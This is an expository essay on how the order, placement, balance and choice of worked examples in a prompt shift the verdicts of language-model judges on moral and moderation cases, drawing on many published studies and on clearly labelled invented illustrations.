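Many answers can change between orders even when the spread in accuracy is only two points. Suppose that 100 of 500 yes-or-no cases are so close that each new order settles them at random. Any two orders will disagree on about 50 of those cases, a flip rate of 10 per cent across all 500. The standard deviation of accuracy will be only √(100 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.01, or one point, which is half the average that Li and colleagues measured.

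In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) drew ten examples for each test case, put them in twenty random orders and took the majority answer. When Llama 2 13B rated film reviews on a five-step scale, 58.4 per cent of the reviews it rated correctly by majority vote received a wrong rating under at least one order. On multiple-choice exam questions the figure was 19.5 per cent.

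These figures depend partly on the number of orders tested. If each order independently produced a wrong answer 4 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of cases would have at least one error across twenty orders. But Llama 2's answers varied more than one error per case would explain. Xiang and colleagues also report entropy, which is zero when all twenty answers agree and rises as they become more divided. If only one answer had differed in each unstable review, the average entropy would have been at most 0.17, rather than the reported 0.44.

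Some models were much more consistent. Flan-T5-XXL, which can relate each example to both earlier and later ones, gave mixed answers on only 6.7 per cent of the reviews that it rated correctly by majority vote. But it rated only 36 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 48 per cent for Llama 2.

### More examples, and examples with reasons

Adding a few examples doesn't reliably reduce the effect of order. Zhao and colleagues still saw large variation with 16 examples, and Lu and colleagues found that the variation in GPT-2 sometimes grew as they added more.

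In ordinary classification, using hundreds of examples seems to reduce the effect of their order. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, shuffled the examples three times and counted the answers that changed. On all five datasets, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. Those datasets have between 6 and 151 labels, so ten examples leave many labels out or show them only once. A judge with only two verdicts may benefit less from added examples.

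Grouping a long list of examples by label can sharply reduce accuracy. When Bertsch and colleagues put all the examples of each label together, a version of Llama 2 given 1,169 examples lost 25.7 points of accuracy on a dataset with 151 labels. With few examples, grouping had little effect on that dataset because most labels had hardly any examples to group. A designer might easily create a grouped list by pasting in a policy that lists all its permitted cases before its forbidden ones.

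Adding examples seems to make their order matter more when they include written-out reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put each set of examples in five random orders. As they added examples, the spread in accuracy across those orders stayed low in classification but grew in maths and in questions about detective stories, where the examples included reasoning.

The standard deviation doesn't always grow with more examples. On a fresh sample of geometry problems, it was 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B with 16 examples, 8.1 with 32 and 6.3 with 90. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it rose from 0.8 points to 1.6 over the same range. But for Qwen3 14B, which reasons before it answers, it stayed below one point on number theory with 16 to 128 examples.

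Order also affected GPT-5.2, the strongest model Chung and colleagues tested. They arranged the same examples in two sequences, one where the content changed gradually from each example to the next and one with abrupt changes. With 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 solved 80.4 per cent of problems after the gradual sequence and 72.7 per cent after the abrupt one. With 128 examples, the gap was less than one percentage point.

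Chung and colleagues suggest that the models learn a method from the reasoning instead of just matching similar questions. To test this, they kept every question and answer but gave every example the reasoning from the first one. With 16 geometry examples, the two Qwen3 models did no worse. With 128, their accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points.

For a moral judge, this is a reason not to assume that order will stop mattering if the prompt includes many examples with reasons. If the party example explains that the brother will be glad of the lie, the judge may apply that consideration to a later case, and the effect may depend on what comes in between. But this is an extrapolation. Chung and colleagues changed the task along with the format of the examples, so their results can't show how much of the extra spread comes from the reasons. Moral cases also don't build on each other the way geometry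 lessons do.

Reasons in the model's own style may be safer. When the examples contained reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B had generated itself, its spread on geometry fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points, even though all of that reasoning ended in wrong answers. A designer could try the same with a judge by fixing the verdicts and having it write the explanations, but nobody appears to have tested this on moral cases.

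### Moving the whole block

Researchers can also move the whole block of examples to another part of the prompt without changing their order. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed a block of five examples at the start or end of the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or at the start or end of the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

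Whether the examples came before or after the question made the clearest difference. On multiple-choice exam questions, the models averaged 34 per cent without examples, about 69 per cent with the examples in any of the three positions before the question, and 45 per cent with them after it. The score without examples is low for models of these sizes, so the examples may have helped partly by showing the expected answer format.

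Answers differed between the three earlier places even though accuracy was similar. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block of examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20 per cent of Llama 3 3B's answers and fewer than 10 per cent of the 70B version's. Across all the placements, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters changed up to 45.5 per cent of its answers when sorting news, and nearly every model changed more than 90 per cent of its answers on maths word problems.

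A designer can therefore put the principle and examples in the system prompt and the new case in the user's message without much risk to average accuracy. But switching to this layout partway through a project could change many individual verdicts, especially with a small judge model.

### Moral verdicts by models

The layout of a prompt also affects moral verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changing how the researchers asked for a verdict flipped more verdicts than any other kind of change, including a change of perspective. For example, they asked for the verdict before or after the explanation, and put the instructions in the system prompt or the user's message.

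The closest test of order in moral judgment reverses the order of two options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as a betrayal of loyalty and an act of physical harm, and asked which was worse. They used seven kinds of wrong at six levels of severity and showed every pair in both orders. They checked whether each model's choices formed a consistent ranking of the seven kinds.

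Reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the inconsistencies in it in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2's results changed least often, staying the same in three of its six comparisons. In one of Grok's comparisons, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

The figure of 26 out of 30 is not a flip rate, because seven kinds of wrong make 21 pairs and reversing a single pair can be enough to change a ranking. The bias is also towards a position in the question, so a designer can largely cancel it by asking twice, once in each order. Still, the experiment shows that moral content doesn't prevent order effects, even when both orders contain the same information.

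An older experiment shows a similar bias among answer options. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 almost always gave the same answer when asked how much praise a company chairman deserved for a beneficial side effect. It no longer consistently gave that answer when the researchers reversed the order of the options. When asked to describe its own politics, the model chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6 per cent of runs when that option came last, and "strongly liberal" in 99.3 per cent when the order was reversed.

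### Moral verdicts by people

People's moral judgments depend on order too. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. Some pairs contrasted harming with failing to help. Others described the same conduct with outcomes that differed by luck, such as drunk driving that does or doesn't kill someone. The best-known scenarios were trolley problems, in which a person can save five people through an action that leads to one death. Order affected the judgments of all three groups by a similar amount.

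Order usually changed verdicts on one scenario in a pair more than on the other. In the trolley problems, it affected verdicts about diverting the trolley with a switch more than verdicts about pushing someone off a footbridge. People were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read the footbridge case first. Verdicts on the footbridge case seem to have been firmer, and so to have influenced verdicts on the switch case more than the other way round.

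Order also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. A designer who tests a few cases before writing a judge's principle may also be influenced by the order of those cases.

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two trolley problems in random order and rated the act in each from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of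 the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

Neither the delay nor expertise reduced the order effects. Philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics, and so were participants who said they already had stable opinions on these problems or were experts on them.

These experiments are only loosely comparable to a language-model judge reading worked examples. The participants judged the first case themselves and may have wanted to stay consistent with that verdict, whereas a model judge reads verdicts that someone else supplied. The ratings also can't be converted into flip rates, so the experiments don't show whether people or models are more sensitive to order.

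The order in which human annotators read cases affects how far a developer can trust their verdicts to check a judge. If every annotator reads the cases in the same order, that order can influence all their verdicts in the same direction, and the annotators may still agree closely with each other. Giving each annotator a different order would keep the influence from concentrating on the same cases.

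## How much depends on which cases are shown?

Replacing the worked examples with others can change many of a judge's verdicts, even when the number of examples for each verdict stays the same. The best evidence comes from content moderation. No published experiment on models that judge conduct appears to vary only the cases while keeping the label balance fixed.

### Examples that resemble the new case

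A designer can show the same examples every time or pick new ones for each case. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*. They had four models label 3,000 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless from their titles. Half of the videos were harmful, ranging from misinformation and hate to clickbait and dangerous stunts. Without examples, the models were right 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Adding 8 to 14 examples raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

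For each new title, Bonagiri and colleagues used a program to select labelled titles that together covered as much of its content as possible. They compared three ways of measuring similarity. BM25 matches shared sequences of words. Cosine similarity compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole title. BERTScore, which matches each word of the new title with the closest word in the example, gave the best accuracy. The number of examples made little difference. GPT-4o mini scored 78.2 per cent with 8 and 78.13 per cent with 14. The researchers suggest that eight examples already covered most of a short title's content.

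These results don't isolate the effect of the choice of cases, because a program that selects similar titles also tends to select similar labels. For a title about a betting trick, it will mostly select other gambling titles, and most of those are probably harmful. A model could then get the right answer by choosing the most common label among the examples, so majority-label bias would make it more accurate.

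Bonagiri and colleagues also tested requiring the program to pick equal numbers of harmful and harmless titles as examples. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini generally did better without that rule. The rule removes the hint given by the majority label and replaces close matches with less similar titles. The experiment can't show which of these effects matters more. An unbalanced set helps only if the stored verdicts are right for the new case. If past moderators were too harsh on a subject, similar examples would make the model too harsh as well.

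The best order depended on the model. The two GPT models did better when the most similar title came last, while Mistral and Llama 2 did better when the titles appeared in the order the program had selected them.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, gave past cases even more influence. Their system retrieves similar past decisions, a language model marks which ones apply as precedents, and their verdicts determine the new one. Whoever chooses the cases in the archive therefore has a large degree of control over the verdicts. Chen and Zhang tested the system on comments from three Reddit communities and on toxicity ratings by two groups of people. Retrieving more cases usually raised accuracy, unlike with the video titles. Precedents worked significantly better than written guidelines only when they were binding.

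### Examples that divide annotators

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) held the label balance fixed by using twenty examples in every few-shot prompt, ten of each label. They had six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, detect sexism, hate speech or offensive language in five datasets.

The examples were chosen by how much human annotators had disagreed about them, measured as entropy, which here reaches 0.69 when both labels are equally likely. "Difficult" examples had the highest entropy for their label, "ambiguous" ones had entropy near the median, and a third set was random. In four of the five datasets the median was below 0.08, which corresponds to less than 2 per cent doubt about the label, so most of the "ambiguous" examples were probably clear-cut despite their name.

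Each set appeared in two arrangements, one with all ten negative examples first and one shuffled. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Ambiguous examples with the negatives first had the highest average across all models and datasets, 0.683. Random examples averaged 0.673 and 0.675 in the two arrangements, so choosing examples by disagreement raised the score by only about 0.01.

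Individual models' scores changed more than these averages suggest. Across the published scores, replacing one set of examples with another in the same arrangement changed macro-F1 by 0.032 on average, and rearranging the same set changed it by 0.027. Both figures leave out one score that duplicates another model's and looks like a copying error. *Order Matters* also found that the choice of examples had a slightly larger effect than their order.

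A judge's strictness can change a lot even when its score stays stable. The table shows two models' results on 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and COVID-19. Human annotators found 33 per cent of them offensive. In every row, the prompt has ten inoffensive examples followed by ten offensive ones. The last two columns can be calculated from the published F1 scores and the number of tweets with each label.

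| Model | Examples | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ambiguous | 0.690 | 70% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | Difficult | 0.669 | 70% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 0.696 | 70% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | Ambiguous | 0.761 | 77% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | Difficult | 0.716 | 73% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | Random | 0.700 | 70% | 58% |

The smaller model was right 70 per cent of the time with each of the three sets of examples. But it flagged 54 per cent of the tweets with the random set and 36 per cent with the difficult set, so at least 17 per cent of its verdicts must have changed. Neither the balance nor the order of the labels can explain this, because both stayed the same.

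Formatting may explain some of the difference, since Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco counted answers in the wrong format as "not offensive". They also used only one set of examples of each kind per dataset. The results therefore show that different examples can make a model much stricter, but not that difficult examples generally make models more lenient.

The judge of video answers changed its verdicts less. When Ahmad and colleagues tested two balanced sets of examples on MSVD-QA, at least 15 of the judge's 200 verdicts differed between the sets. Their sets had four examples each and differed only by chance, whereas Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco used twenty examples and deliberately chose different kinds.

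### Balanced draws in law and product reviews

Drawing examples at random several times shows how much luck matters when nobody selects them for a purpose. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, included an early test of this kind. For each of eight tasks with two possible answers, the researchers made five prompts, each containing two random examples of each answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and a smaller open model, Incite-Instruct-7B.

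For the smaller model, the best and worst prompts differed significantly on all eight tasks. They were more than 20 points apart on the task of judging whether a court is overruling an earlier decision. GPT-3.5 showed a significant difference on six tasks, but not on the overruling task. Picking the best and worst of five prompts makes a significant result easier to get, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. Both models are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current judges.

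Balancing the labels doesn't guarantee consistent accuracy either. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) tested 100 random draws of four examples for classifying film and product reviews as positive or negative. On the film reviews, accuracy varied much more between balanced sets than between sets where all four labels were the same. On the Amazon product reviews, average accuracy was 87.8 per cent with four positive examples and 83.3 per cent with two positive and two negative. Balancing the labels removes one source of bias, but a designer still has to test several balanced sets.

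### What the moral datasets have shown so far

The closest test on moral cases is in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023), where GPT-4 judged whether statements about justice were reasonable. The statements come in groups of four with nearly the same wording, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, one speaker claims to deserve community service instead of jail for stealing only a candy bar, and another claims the same for killing only two people instead of twenty. GPT-4 had to judge all four statements correctly to get credit for the group.

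The researchers compared randomly chosen examples with the ones most similar to the new statements. With three examples, GPT-4 got 70 per cent of groups right using random ones and 69 per cent using similar ones. With fifty, it got 77 per cent right using random ones and 86 per cent using similar ones. The test had only 100 groups, so the nine-point gap could be partly due to chance.

Rodionov and colleagues don't report the balance of verdicts among the similar examples, but majority-label bias is an unlikely explanation for the gain. The four statements in a group are so alike that they would be shown with mostly the same examples. A model that followed the majority label would tend to give all four the same verdict and get the group wrong. The similar examples probably helped because of what they were about. But the experiment measured only accuracy and doesn't show how verdicts vary between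 sets of examples chosen in the same way.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared ten kinds of prompt, two of which contained five worked examples. On short dilemmas from ETHICS, Claude Sonnet 4 was 94 per cent accurate with or without examples. The paper also used longer conflicts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where a verdict can blame the poster, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. On these, examples with brief reasons gave Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro their best accuracy, 66 and 60 per cent respectively. Examples have more room to help on the longer conflicts, so the choice of examples may also matter most there, but nobody appears to have tested this.

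In *Right vs. Right* (2024), models choose between two defensible actions, such as urging a brother to confess an affair to his wife or keeping his secret. One few-shot prompt contains only examples that choose the first action, and another contains only examples that choose the second. Because all the examples in a prompt give the same verdict, this comparison tests the effect of one-sided labels, not the effect of which cases are shown.

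Language models may also fail to use information in the examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, simple statistical models trained on a person's 20 earlier choices predicted that person's next choices much better than language models given the same 20 choices.

Neither *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* nor the experiment by Sauter and Schirmer varied worked examples.

### One added example, and other scores move

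An example can also affect verdicts on unrelated cases. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a reply that deserved 4 points, the scores of unrelated replies shifted. They give no figures, but the shift prompted them to study how a judge's instructions affect its scores.

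In one experiment, the researchers added a model answer with a score of 5 to a prompt that had none. Across five judges and two sets of questions, between 35 and 49 per cent of scores changed. GPT-4o changed 46 per cent of its scores on both sets. A score on a five-point scale can change more easily than a yes-or-no verdict, and many of the scores changed by only one point.

A reference answer differs slightly from a worked example because it answers the same question as the reply being judged. It gives the judge useful information, and including it in the prompt generally brought scores closer to human ones, so some of the changes were corrections. But when the researchers attached a score from 1 to 4 to the reference answer, three of the judges tended to give the reply a similar score. For a judge of conduct, the equivalent risk is that including one case labelled mildly wrong leads it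 to rate other cases as mildly wrong too.

### Would any text have had the same effect?

Worked examples add text to the prompt as well as verdicts, and text alone can shift moral judgments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and three small open models moral cases preceded by short stories with no moral bearing. The stories described pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers compared the results with those from prompts that had no story.

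On 680 difficult dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. On the dataset's 687 easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama 3.2 3B was 30 points less likely to choose the right action after unpleasant stories than with no story. But no model was more than 9 points less likely to do so after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones, so at least 20 of Llama's 30 points came from adding a story of any kind.

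The content of the story mattered far more in another test, where models judged everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would answer "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with neutral stories. On the Reddit conflicts, the stories changed the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 points, but the direction varied between models. GPT-4.1 showed smaller effects than the other models, so these figures may overstate the effect on the strongest judges.

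The models may have treated the stories as somewhat relevant. In the MoralChoice test, the word "Later" connected each story to the dilemma, as if both had happened to the same person. In one case, Qwen3 4B's reasoning included the possibility that trouble with a messy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood. Someone's mood can help predict their actions, but it is a poor basis for deciding what they should do.

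Worked examples could have the same kind of effect. In the running prompt, the impermissible cases also have more unpleasant subjects, such as failing brakes, than the permissible ones. If the judge becomes stricter after an extra impermissible example, it may be responding to the verdict or to the unpleasant subject.

A designer could separate the two by testing the same cases with their verdicts removed and with their verdicts swapped. The table shows invented results for the novel.

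| Prompt | Log-odds of "permissible" |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.70 |
| Four cases without verdicts | 1.00 |
| Four cases with their original verdicts | 1.10 |
| Four cases with swapped verdicts | 0.90 |

The original examples raise the log-odds by 0.40. If the verdicts push equally hard in both directions,

effect of the verdicts = (1.10 − 0.90) / 2 = 0.10

effect of the cases as text = (1.10 + 0.90) / 2 − 0.70 = 0.30.

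Here three quarters of the shift would have happened without any verdicts. The prompt without verdicts also provides a check on the assumption of equal pushes. If the pushes are equal, its log-odds should be halfway between those of the other two prompts with cases, as they are here. With a real judge they might not be, for instance if it gives little weight to a verdict that plainly contradicts the principle, such as "permissible" for the seller who lied about the brakes.

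Swapping the verdicts also changes their order. The running prompt ends with "permissible", but the swapped version ends with "impermissible", so recency bias could be mistaken for an effect of the verdicts. Reversing the order of the cases at the same time restores the original pattern of verdicts, but it changes which case comes last, so a careful test would average over several orders. In the version without verdicts, it would also replace each verdict with a neutral word to keep the prompt's layout the same.

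The designer could measure the effect of choosing different cases by repeating the test with perhaps ten balanced sets. If the judge's log-odds vary as much between sets when the verdicts are left out as when they are included, the judge is mostly reacting to the subject matter. A clearer principle or better-chosen verdicts would then do little to reduce the variation, and the designer would need cases on more varied or more neutral subjects. If the log-odds differ between sets only when the verdicts are included, the judge is using the examples as precedents, and the designer should check whether they are the right ones.

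## Why do examples move a verdict, and when is the movement an error?

Worked examples change a verdict because the model copies information from their verdict words when it reaches the new case, and it copies more from some examples than from others. Researchers have traced this copying in small open models that classify text, including hate speech, but apparently never in a model that judges conduct. The mechanism explains why verdicts that appear often or late in the examples influence the model more. We can't tell from the mechanism whether a changed verdict is a mistake, because a judge should learn something from its examples.

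### How a verdict word reaches the new case

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list in every layer. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the judge reaches the final "Verdict:", a head compares a description of the new case (the query) with a description attached to each earlier token (the key). Each comparison gives a score. The head turns the scores into weights that sum to one, then adds up the contents of the earlier tokens (their values) in those proportions. If sⱼ is the score of token j and vⱼ is its value, then

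weight wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, found attention heads that promote particular labels from the worked examples. They gave two models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, four labelled sentences from reviews, news or posts that might contain hate speech. They replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar" so that the models couldn't rely on the labels' meaning. In each model, six heads mainly promoted "foo" and six mainly promoted "bar". Disabling the six heads for the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent.

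Yu and Ananiadou compare the query and the key to two towers that together measure how similar the new case is to each example. They argue that majority-label bias arises because each copy of a label adds to that label's total weight. When they removed one of the two "foo" examples, the total weight on "foo" fell and the weight on "bar" rose. They attribute recency bias to the similarity scores, which depend partly on position and tend to be higher for later tokens.

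The running prompt can illustrate both biases with invented numbers. Suppose that a head attends only to the four verdict words and scores the party 0.8, the car 0.4, the degree 0.2 and the poker game 0 for similarity to the novel, and that it adds 0.2 for each step towards the end of the prompt.

| Examples in order | Weight on "permissible" |
|---|---|
| Car (I), party (P), degree (I), poker (P) | 58% |
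| Car (I), party (P), magician (P), poker (P) | 80% |
| Party (P), poker (P), car (I), degree (I) | 44% |

The magician's case also scores 0 for similarity, but adding it raises the weight on "permissible" by 22 points. Moving the two impermissible cases to the end shifts most of the weight to "impermissible".

Yu and Ananiadou tested their explanations by altering the twelve heads. Strengthening the rarer label reduced the accuracy changes caused by label imbalance by 29 per cent in Llama and 15 per cent in GPT-J. Removing the effect of position reduced the spread in accuracy between orders by 23 per cent in Llama and 11 per cent in GPT-J. Most of both biases remained, so these heads can't be the only cause. They suggest that position also affects what earlier layers pass on.

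### Heads that pull towards late examples, and heads that push back

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced more of the process in three newer models with three to four billion parameters. About twenty heads in the middle layers record the category of each example sentence at the label that follows it. When a model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers find labels with a matching category and copy them.

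They confirmed this by copying parts of the model's computation from one prompt into another. When they swapped the labels in Qwen3-4B, the values at the label tokens carried 86 per cent of the effect on the answer. When they replaced an example sentence with one from the other category, the keys carried most of the effect.

Gao and Gao measure effects in nats, the natural unit of log-odds. A change of one nat multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.72, enough to lower the novel's probability of "permissible" from 0.75 to 0.52. Reordering twelve examples did not change the average log-odds of the correct label, but it changed the log-odds by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

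The heads that copy labels favour late examples, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first and the last. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract the most recent label. With the brakes disabled, the model favoured whichever label came last. Recency bias may therefore vary between models because these opposing effects cancel more completely in some than in others.

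A single copying head gives an example that matches the item being judged only about 1.2 to 1.5 times the weight of one that doesn't, a difference of 0.2 to 0.4 nats. Within that head, several irrelevant approvals can therefore outweigh one relevant rejection.

More matching examples don't add weight indefinitely. In one attention head, matching labels received 18 per cent of the attention when there were six of them and 19 per cent when there were nine. The share of examples with each verdict may therefore matter more than how many there are.

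A moral judge's answer words already have meanings, which made-up labels lack. Gao and Gao also tested real labels, such as "animal" and "food". They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with the two labels swapped, to separate the influence of the examples from that of the words' meanings. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the examples contributed 7.3 nats and the meanings 6.8. Most of the meanings' influence came from outside the heads that copy labels. If moral verdicts work the same way, a judge's existing view of a case affects its verdict about as much as the examples do.

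### Does it matter whether the example verdicts are right?

An early experiment suggested that models hardly use the verdicts in their examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested twelve models on up to 26 datasets, including hate speech, with sixteen examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which answers are possible, what the inputs look like and how to lay out a reply.

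Random labels did even less harm when Min and colleagues drew them in the dataset's true proportions instead of evenly, which suggests that the balance of labels still mattered.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the experiment with newer models and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. Random labels lowered the average log-probability that Llama-2 70B gave to the correct label by 0.34 on hate speech and 0.51 on film reviews. In a typical case, that means the probability fell by 29 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. Accuracy often changed much less.

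Kossen and colleagues give three more reasons for the different conclusions. Min and colleagues stopped at sixteen examples, and random labels do more harm in longer prompts. They also mostly tested smaller models, which react less to random labels. On some of their tasks, the models may have done little better than guessing, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

Models can also learn labels they could not have known beforehand. Kossen and colleagues used private messages between two of the researchers and asked models which of the two had written each one. Almost every model did better than chance after reading labelled messages.

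Examples did not fully override what the models had learned in training. When Kossen and colleagues reversed the labels, so that positive reviews counted as "negative", the models learned the reversal but remained less certain than with normal labels. After a point, adding more examples no longer narrowed the gap. Telling the models about the reversal helped only when the prompt contained few examples.

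A judge that strongly tends to rate kind lies as permissible may therefore shift only partway when its examples label them impermissible. Kossen and colleagues similarly warn that, in methods such as Constitutional AI, prompts may fail to overwrite a model's earlier leanings, and later text from a user could easily override the prompt.

### Order: an error if the examples are a set

The four cases in the running prompt have no dates, ranks or other sign that one replaces another, so they support the same conclusions in any order. If reordering them changes the verdict on the novel, either at least one of the two verdicts is wrong or the case was too close to call. The size of the movement matters more than whether the verdict flips, because even a trivial movement can flip a close case.

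Statisticians call data exchangeable when their order carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, that a model's predictions shouldn't change on average after it generates extra data for itself, because those data add no new information. They found that leading families of models violated this requirement.

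The practical effect of example order can still be small. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) tried sixteen orders of the eight examples that preceded each of 1,200 exam questions. The probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the correct answer varied across orders with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. These questions tested knowledge, and verdicts on close moral cases could be less stable.

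In some prompts, the order of the examples has a meaning. If rulings are dated and later ones replace earlier ones, for example, a judge should give the last ruling more weight. Chlon and colleagues showed that models need information about position for such tasks. When they reset the position of every example, predictions from an unordered series became 21 times less variable across orders. But when the first example determined the answer, the model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 0.12 to 0.66. Sensitivity to order is therefore useful in general, and is an error only when the prompt presents the examples as an unordered set.

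### Label balance: sometimes evidence, often not

If most of the examples are permissible, a judge could reasonably infer that most new cases will be too. Suppose that without examples it gives the novel log-odds of 0.70, or odds of about 2 to 1. Bayes' rule splits the odds into two factors:

odds of "permissible" = [P(case | permissible) / P(case | impermissible)] × [r / (1 − r)]

Here r is the share of all cases that are permissible. If the judge has no idea what r is, its best estimate is one half, and the second factor is 1. Now suppose it reads n randomly sampled examples, k of them permissible. If every value of r seemed equally likely beforehand, the new estimate is

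r = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

*BayesBench* (2026) uses the same rule as the standard for judging models' predictions of coin flips. For three permissible examples out of four, r is 4/6 and the second factor is 2, which doubles the odds for the novel to about 4 to 1.

| Permissible examples out of four | Estimate of r | Shift in log-odds | Probability for the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | −1.61 | 0.29 |
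| 1 | 0.33 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | +0.69 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.83 | +1.61 | 0.91 |

The table is based only on the count of verdicts, not on what the examples show about kind lies. The correct shift is also smaller if the judge already has a good estimate of how common each verdict is. If it had already been given nine permissible and nine impermissible cases, three approvals out of four would raise r only to 13/24, a shift of 0.17.

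This reading is mistaken whenever the designer chose the balance. If the designer decides to show three permissible cases and one impermissible case, the judge will see three approvals whatever the true value of r, so the count is no evidence about r and the judge's estimate should stay at one half. The same is true if the designer writes the examples by hand to cover different topics, as designers of judge prompts often do.

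Constitutional AI prints six examples with reasoning, four of which favour reply (B). They would justify a shift of ln(5/3), or 0.51, towards (B) if read as a random sample. But the same assistant writes both replies, so there is no reason to expect the better one to come second more often.

Even a random sample misleads if the new cases come from a different source. For example, a random sample of posts that users have reported will overstate how common harmful posts are on the whole platform.

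There is also a moral objection to using the label count, even when it is good evidence. A court shouldn't convict someone because most recent defendants were guilty. Relying on the usual rate may make a judge right more often, but a person's verdict then depends partly on how other people behaved. A designer who wants each case judged on its merits should treat any shift caused by the balance of labels as an error, even if it improves accuracy.

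Models don't reliably make the Bayesian calculation. In *BayesBench*, smaller models' predictions for a biased coin often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The video judge's approvals rose by about thirty percentage points when three of the four examples were "Yes". A log-odds shift of 0.69 could explain that rise only if about three in ten answers had started with a probability of "Yes" between 0.33 and 0.50.

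*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found a closer match, but with less weight on older flips. Its calculation keeps a running total for each outcome, starting from 1 in the simplest version. Before adding each new flip, it multiplies both totals by a number γ, which is slightly below 1 for many models. Giving older flips less weight is sensible if the coin's bias may change, as it did halfway through the test.

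The same discount produces recency bias when applied to a fixed set of examples. With an invented γ of 0.8, the verdicts I P I P shift the log-odds of "permissible" by +0.17, while P P I I shifts them by −0.35. Both sequences contain two of each verdict, so a Bayesian calculation without the discount would give zero for both.

Copying can also override the evidence in the case being judged. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then asked about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12 per cent or less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers almost always encoded the correct answer, but later layers overrode it. One correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent when it came last and had no effect when it came first.

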